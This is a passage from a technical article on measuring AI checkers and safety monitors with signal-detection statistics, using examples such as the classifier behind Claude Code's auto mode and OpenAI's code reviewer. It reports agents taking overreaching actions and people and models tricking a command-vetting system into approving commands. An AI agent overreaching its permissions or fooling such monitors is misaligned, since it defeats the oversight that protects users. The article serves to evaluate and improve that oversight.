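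Prediction-powered inference, the method in the last row, averages human labels on a sample of each worker model's own outputs. It then adjusts that average by the difference between the checker's pass rate on the whole stream and its pass rate on the sample. The adjustment is smaller when the checker is less informative, so the estimate relies more on the human labels instead of becoming unstable. Here, the method ranked the worker models correctly but overstated the lead.

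Lee and colleagues object that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the labelled sample has a different share of sound outputs from the stream, a difference that doesn't bias the Rogan–Gladen correction. The two papers address different changes. Prediction-powered inference looks safer with a fresh random sample from each worker model. The Rogan–Gladen correction is better with an older labelled set that has a different mix of sound and flawed outputs, provided H and F have stayed the same.

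The hit rate H must also be measured in the same unit as the pass rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a checker that caught about a fifth of the known error patterns in customer-transaction agents. The correction suggests that the true error rate was three to six times the reported one, but the paper presents this only as an order-of-magnitude illustration. H was measured per error pattern, while the reported rate was measured per conversation turn.

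*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction more carefully. GPT-5.4 sorted 65,704 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers into similar and not similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar ones and wrongly called 3 of the other 94 similar. The researchers calculated the interval by resampling whole papers 10,000 times, because pairs from the same paper aren't independent, and they redrew the two error rates each time.

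### Ways to move the threshold

A developer who finds the threshold in the wrong place can move it in several ways, some of which also affect d′.

| Method | Effect on c | Effect on d′ | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off on graded scores | Any shift that the scores allow | None, if the curves are equally wide | Well understood, but needs well-spread scores |
| Instructions | Usually a shift, of unpredictable size | Usually small | Several studies |
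| Voting rule | A shift with each vote required | Rises if the checkers make different mistakes | Tested on feedback to students |
| Withholding the worker model's account | Either direction | Either direction | Mixed |
| Replacing the account with a summary | Unknown | Unknown | Proposed by Chen and colleagues, who didn't test it |

A cut-off is the most direct method, because the developer can choose it by weighing the harm of misses against that of false alarms, without knowing the shape of the curves. Take the invented five-point ratings from the section on calculation, and suppose that a tenth of the outputs are flawed and a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. In 1,000 outputs, rejecting only those rated 5 leads to 40 misses and 54 false alarms, or 454 units of harm if a false alarm counts as one. Rejecting those rated 4 or 5 leads to 384 units, and rejecting those rated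 3 or higher leads to 410, so the best cut-off is 4. The developer should then measure H and F on other outputs, since the chosen cut-off may have done well on the first set partly by luck.

This fails for a checker like Qwen3-Next, which was almost equally confident whether it was right or wrong, and it works less well for models whose scores bunch near 0 and 1 after they reason.

Instructions can shift the rejection threshold of any checker. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the code reviewer that OpenAI trained for its Codex coding system. They steered it with guidelines that ranged from reporting only "the most critical and certain breaking issues" to sharing as many findings as possible. Under the more inclusive guidelines, the reviewer found more real bugs but also raised more spurious ones. When it could search the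 whole repository and run code, it found more real bugs and raised fewer spurious ones, which shifting the threshold alone can't achieve.

Voting rules shift the threshold in steps. In theory they can also raise d′, because independent mistakes partly cancel, but the gain may be small. The minority veto on student feedback had a d′ of about 1.2, only slightly above the rough 1.1 for a typical single checker, probably because the 14 checkers tended to miss the same errors.

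Withholding the worker model's account has the least predictable effect. It would have reduced false alarms in the restaurant task but raised both hits and false alarms in the image task. The developers of one deployed checker compared several versions of what it reads, and their choice is described below.

### Error rates of deployed checkers

Few developers publish both H and F for a checker in use, but Anthropic does in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Claude Code is a coding agent that normally asks the user before it runs commands or edits files. Users approve 93% of these requests, often without much attention. In auto mode, a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks the riskier actions instead.

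The classifier works in two stages. The first is instructed to "err on the side of blocking" and gives a one-word verdict. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same material and reasons before deciding. The published rates follow, with blocking treated as a rejection.

| | F, on 10,000 ordinary actions | H, on 52 real overreaching actions | H, on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
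| First stage alone | 8.5% | 93.4% | 98.2% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 83% | 94.3% |

For the real actions, the usual formulas give d′ = 2.9 and c = −0.07 for the first stage alone, and d′ = 3.6 and c = 0.85 for both stages together. So the second stage raises the threshold a lot and perhaps improves discriminability too. The rise in d′ only just exceeds its margin of error, and it could also occur if the scores of overreaching actions are spread more than twice as widely as those of ordinary ones.

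The set has only 52 overreaching actions, so the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. These actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overreaching actions that nobody noticed. The synthetic leaks were easier to catch, as planted errors often are.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, most rejections can be wrong. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous (an illustrative figure), only about one block in six would be right. In that case, by the formula for β, the threshold would be optimal if a miss did nearly 50 times as much harm as a false alarm. Anthropic limits the disruption from false alarms by telling a blocked agent the reason, so that it can try a safer route, and by calling in a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

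The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Adding those lowered performance on the overreaching actions. When the classifier saw only the commands, it had the fewest misses, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for. These results support withholding a worker model's explanations from the checker, although Anthropic gives no figures for these versions. They also show that the checker needs to see the user's request.

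A different threshold wouldn't fix most of the misses that Anthropic examined. In these, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary on besthub.dev, describes a separate test with a very different result. Researchers gave Claude Code requests that varied in how specific they were and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones, which gives a d′ of about 0. Some of these actions never reached the classifier, but d′ was still about 0 among the 160 that did. Claude Opus labeled the actions, with some human verification. The result suggests that Anthropic's figures hold only for a mix of actions similar to the one they came from. It doesn't refute those figures, because a test built from ambiguous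 requests should be harder than ordinary traffic.

Trębacz and colleagues report that authors changed their code after 52.7% of the comments from OpenAI's code reviewer. This measure is closer to the share of rejections that are right than to H or F, but it is only a rough guide, since an author may ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one.

They chose a lower hit rate in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that is often wrong. They consider a comment worth making only if its expected benefit exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm plus the cost of checking the comment. Correct comments also have to be checked, so the checking cost raises the threshold above the one given by the formula for β. During training, when the checks grade a model's code and no developer has to read the comments, they accept more false alarms to catch more mistakes.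 The same model may therefore need different thresholds in training and in use.

### Monitoring a checker in use

The rejection rate alone can't show whether a checker has changed. Checker A, with H = 0.80 and F = 0.20, rejects 26% of outputs when a tenth of them are flawed. If the rate rises to 32%, the share of flawed outputs may have doubled, or the checker's c may have dropped by 0.2.

To tell these apart, the developer can mix outputs known to be sound into the stream and record the false-alarm rate, the share of them that the checker rejects. Chen and colleagues also recommend tracking this rate. With 200 such items, a false-alarm rate of 5% has a margin of error of 3 percentage points, which is usually small enough for the developer to notice if the rate doubles. The items should look like current outputs, so the developer should replace them from time to time as the worker model changes.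 The developer can estimate H the same way with known-flawed items, as long as something stops them from reaching users if the checker accepts them.

Planted items won't reveal new types of error. To find those, people need to label a random sample of the outputs the checker accepted. OpenAI monitors approval and rejection rates, escalations and user overrides for Auto-review, its system for vetting an agent's commands. Overrides can reveal false alarms, but users won't report misses they never notice. OpenAI also has people and models try to trick the system, and they have found cases in which it approved commands it shouldn't have.

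The developer should repeat the full test on the same labelled items whenever the checker's model or prompt changes. A new model may have a higher d′ and a different c, so the old cut-off may no longer suit it. The developer should also retest when the worker model changes, because a new worker can change H and F as well as the base rate.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) warn in *Reliability without Validity* that providers sometimes update hosted models without notice, and they describe their results as a snapshot of five weeks in March and April 2026. A scheduled retest, perhaps monthly, would catch such an update even when the developer has changed nothing.

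A checker must do more than repeat its verdicts to pass a retest, because consistent verdicts can still be biased. Norman and colleagues had 21 models compare pairs of answers, and one of the most consistent, Qwen 3 8B, also had the strongest preference for answers in a particular position. A model can also do well on one benchmark and poorly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 on one and twentieth on another, which is a good reason to test a checker on the outputs it will review.

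A report on a checker should give enough detail for somebody else to recalculate the results and judge whether they apply elsewhere:

- the four counts behind H and F, with margins of error, and how many of the verdicts are repeats on the same output
- d′ and c, with the sign convention, and the AUC if the checker gives graded scores
- where the sound and flawed outputs came from, who labelled them, and which worker model wrote them
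- the checker's exact version, prompt and settings, what it could read, and the date of the test
- the base rate and the costs that the developer used to choose the threshold
- any pass rate both before and after correction, with the method and the number of labelled outputs

Fiedler adds that a report comparing two worker models should give H − F for each, with an interval for the difference, and should make weaker claims if H − F is small or differs between the models.
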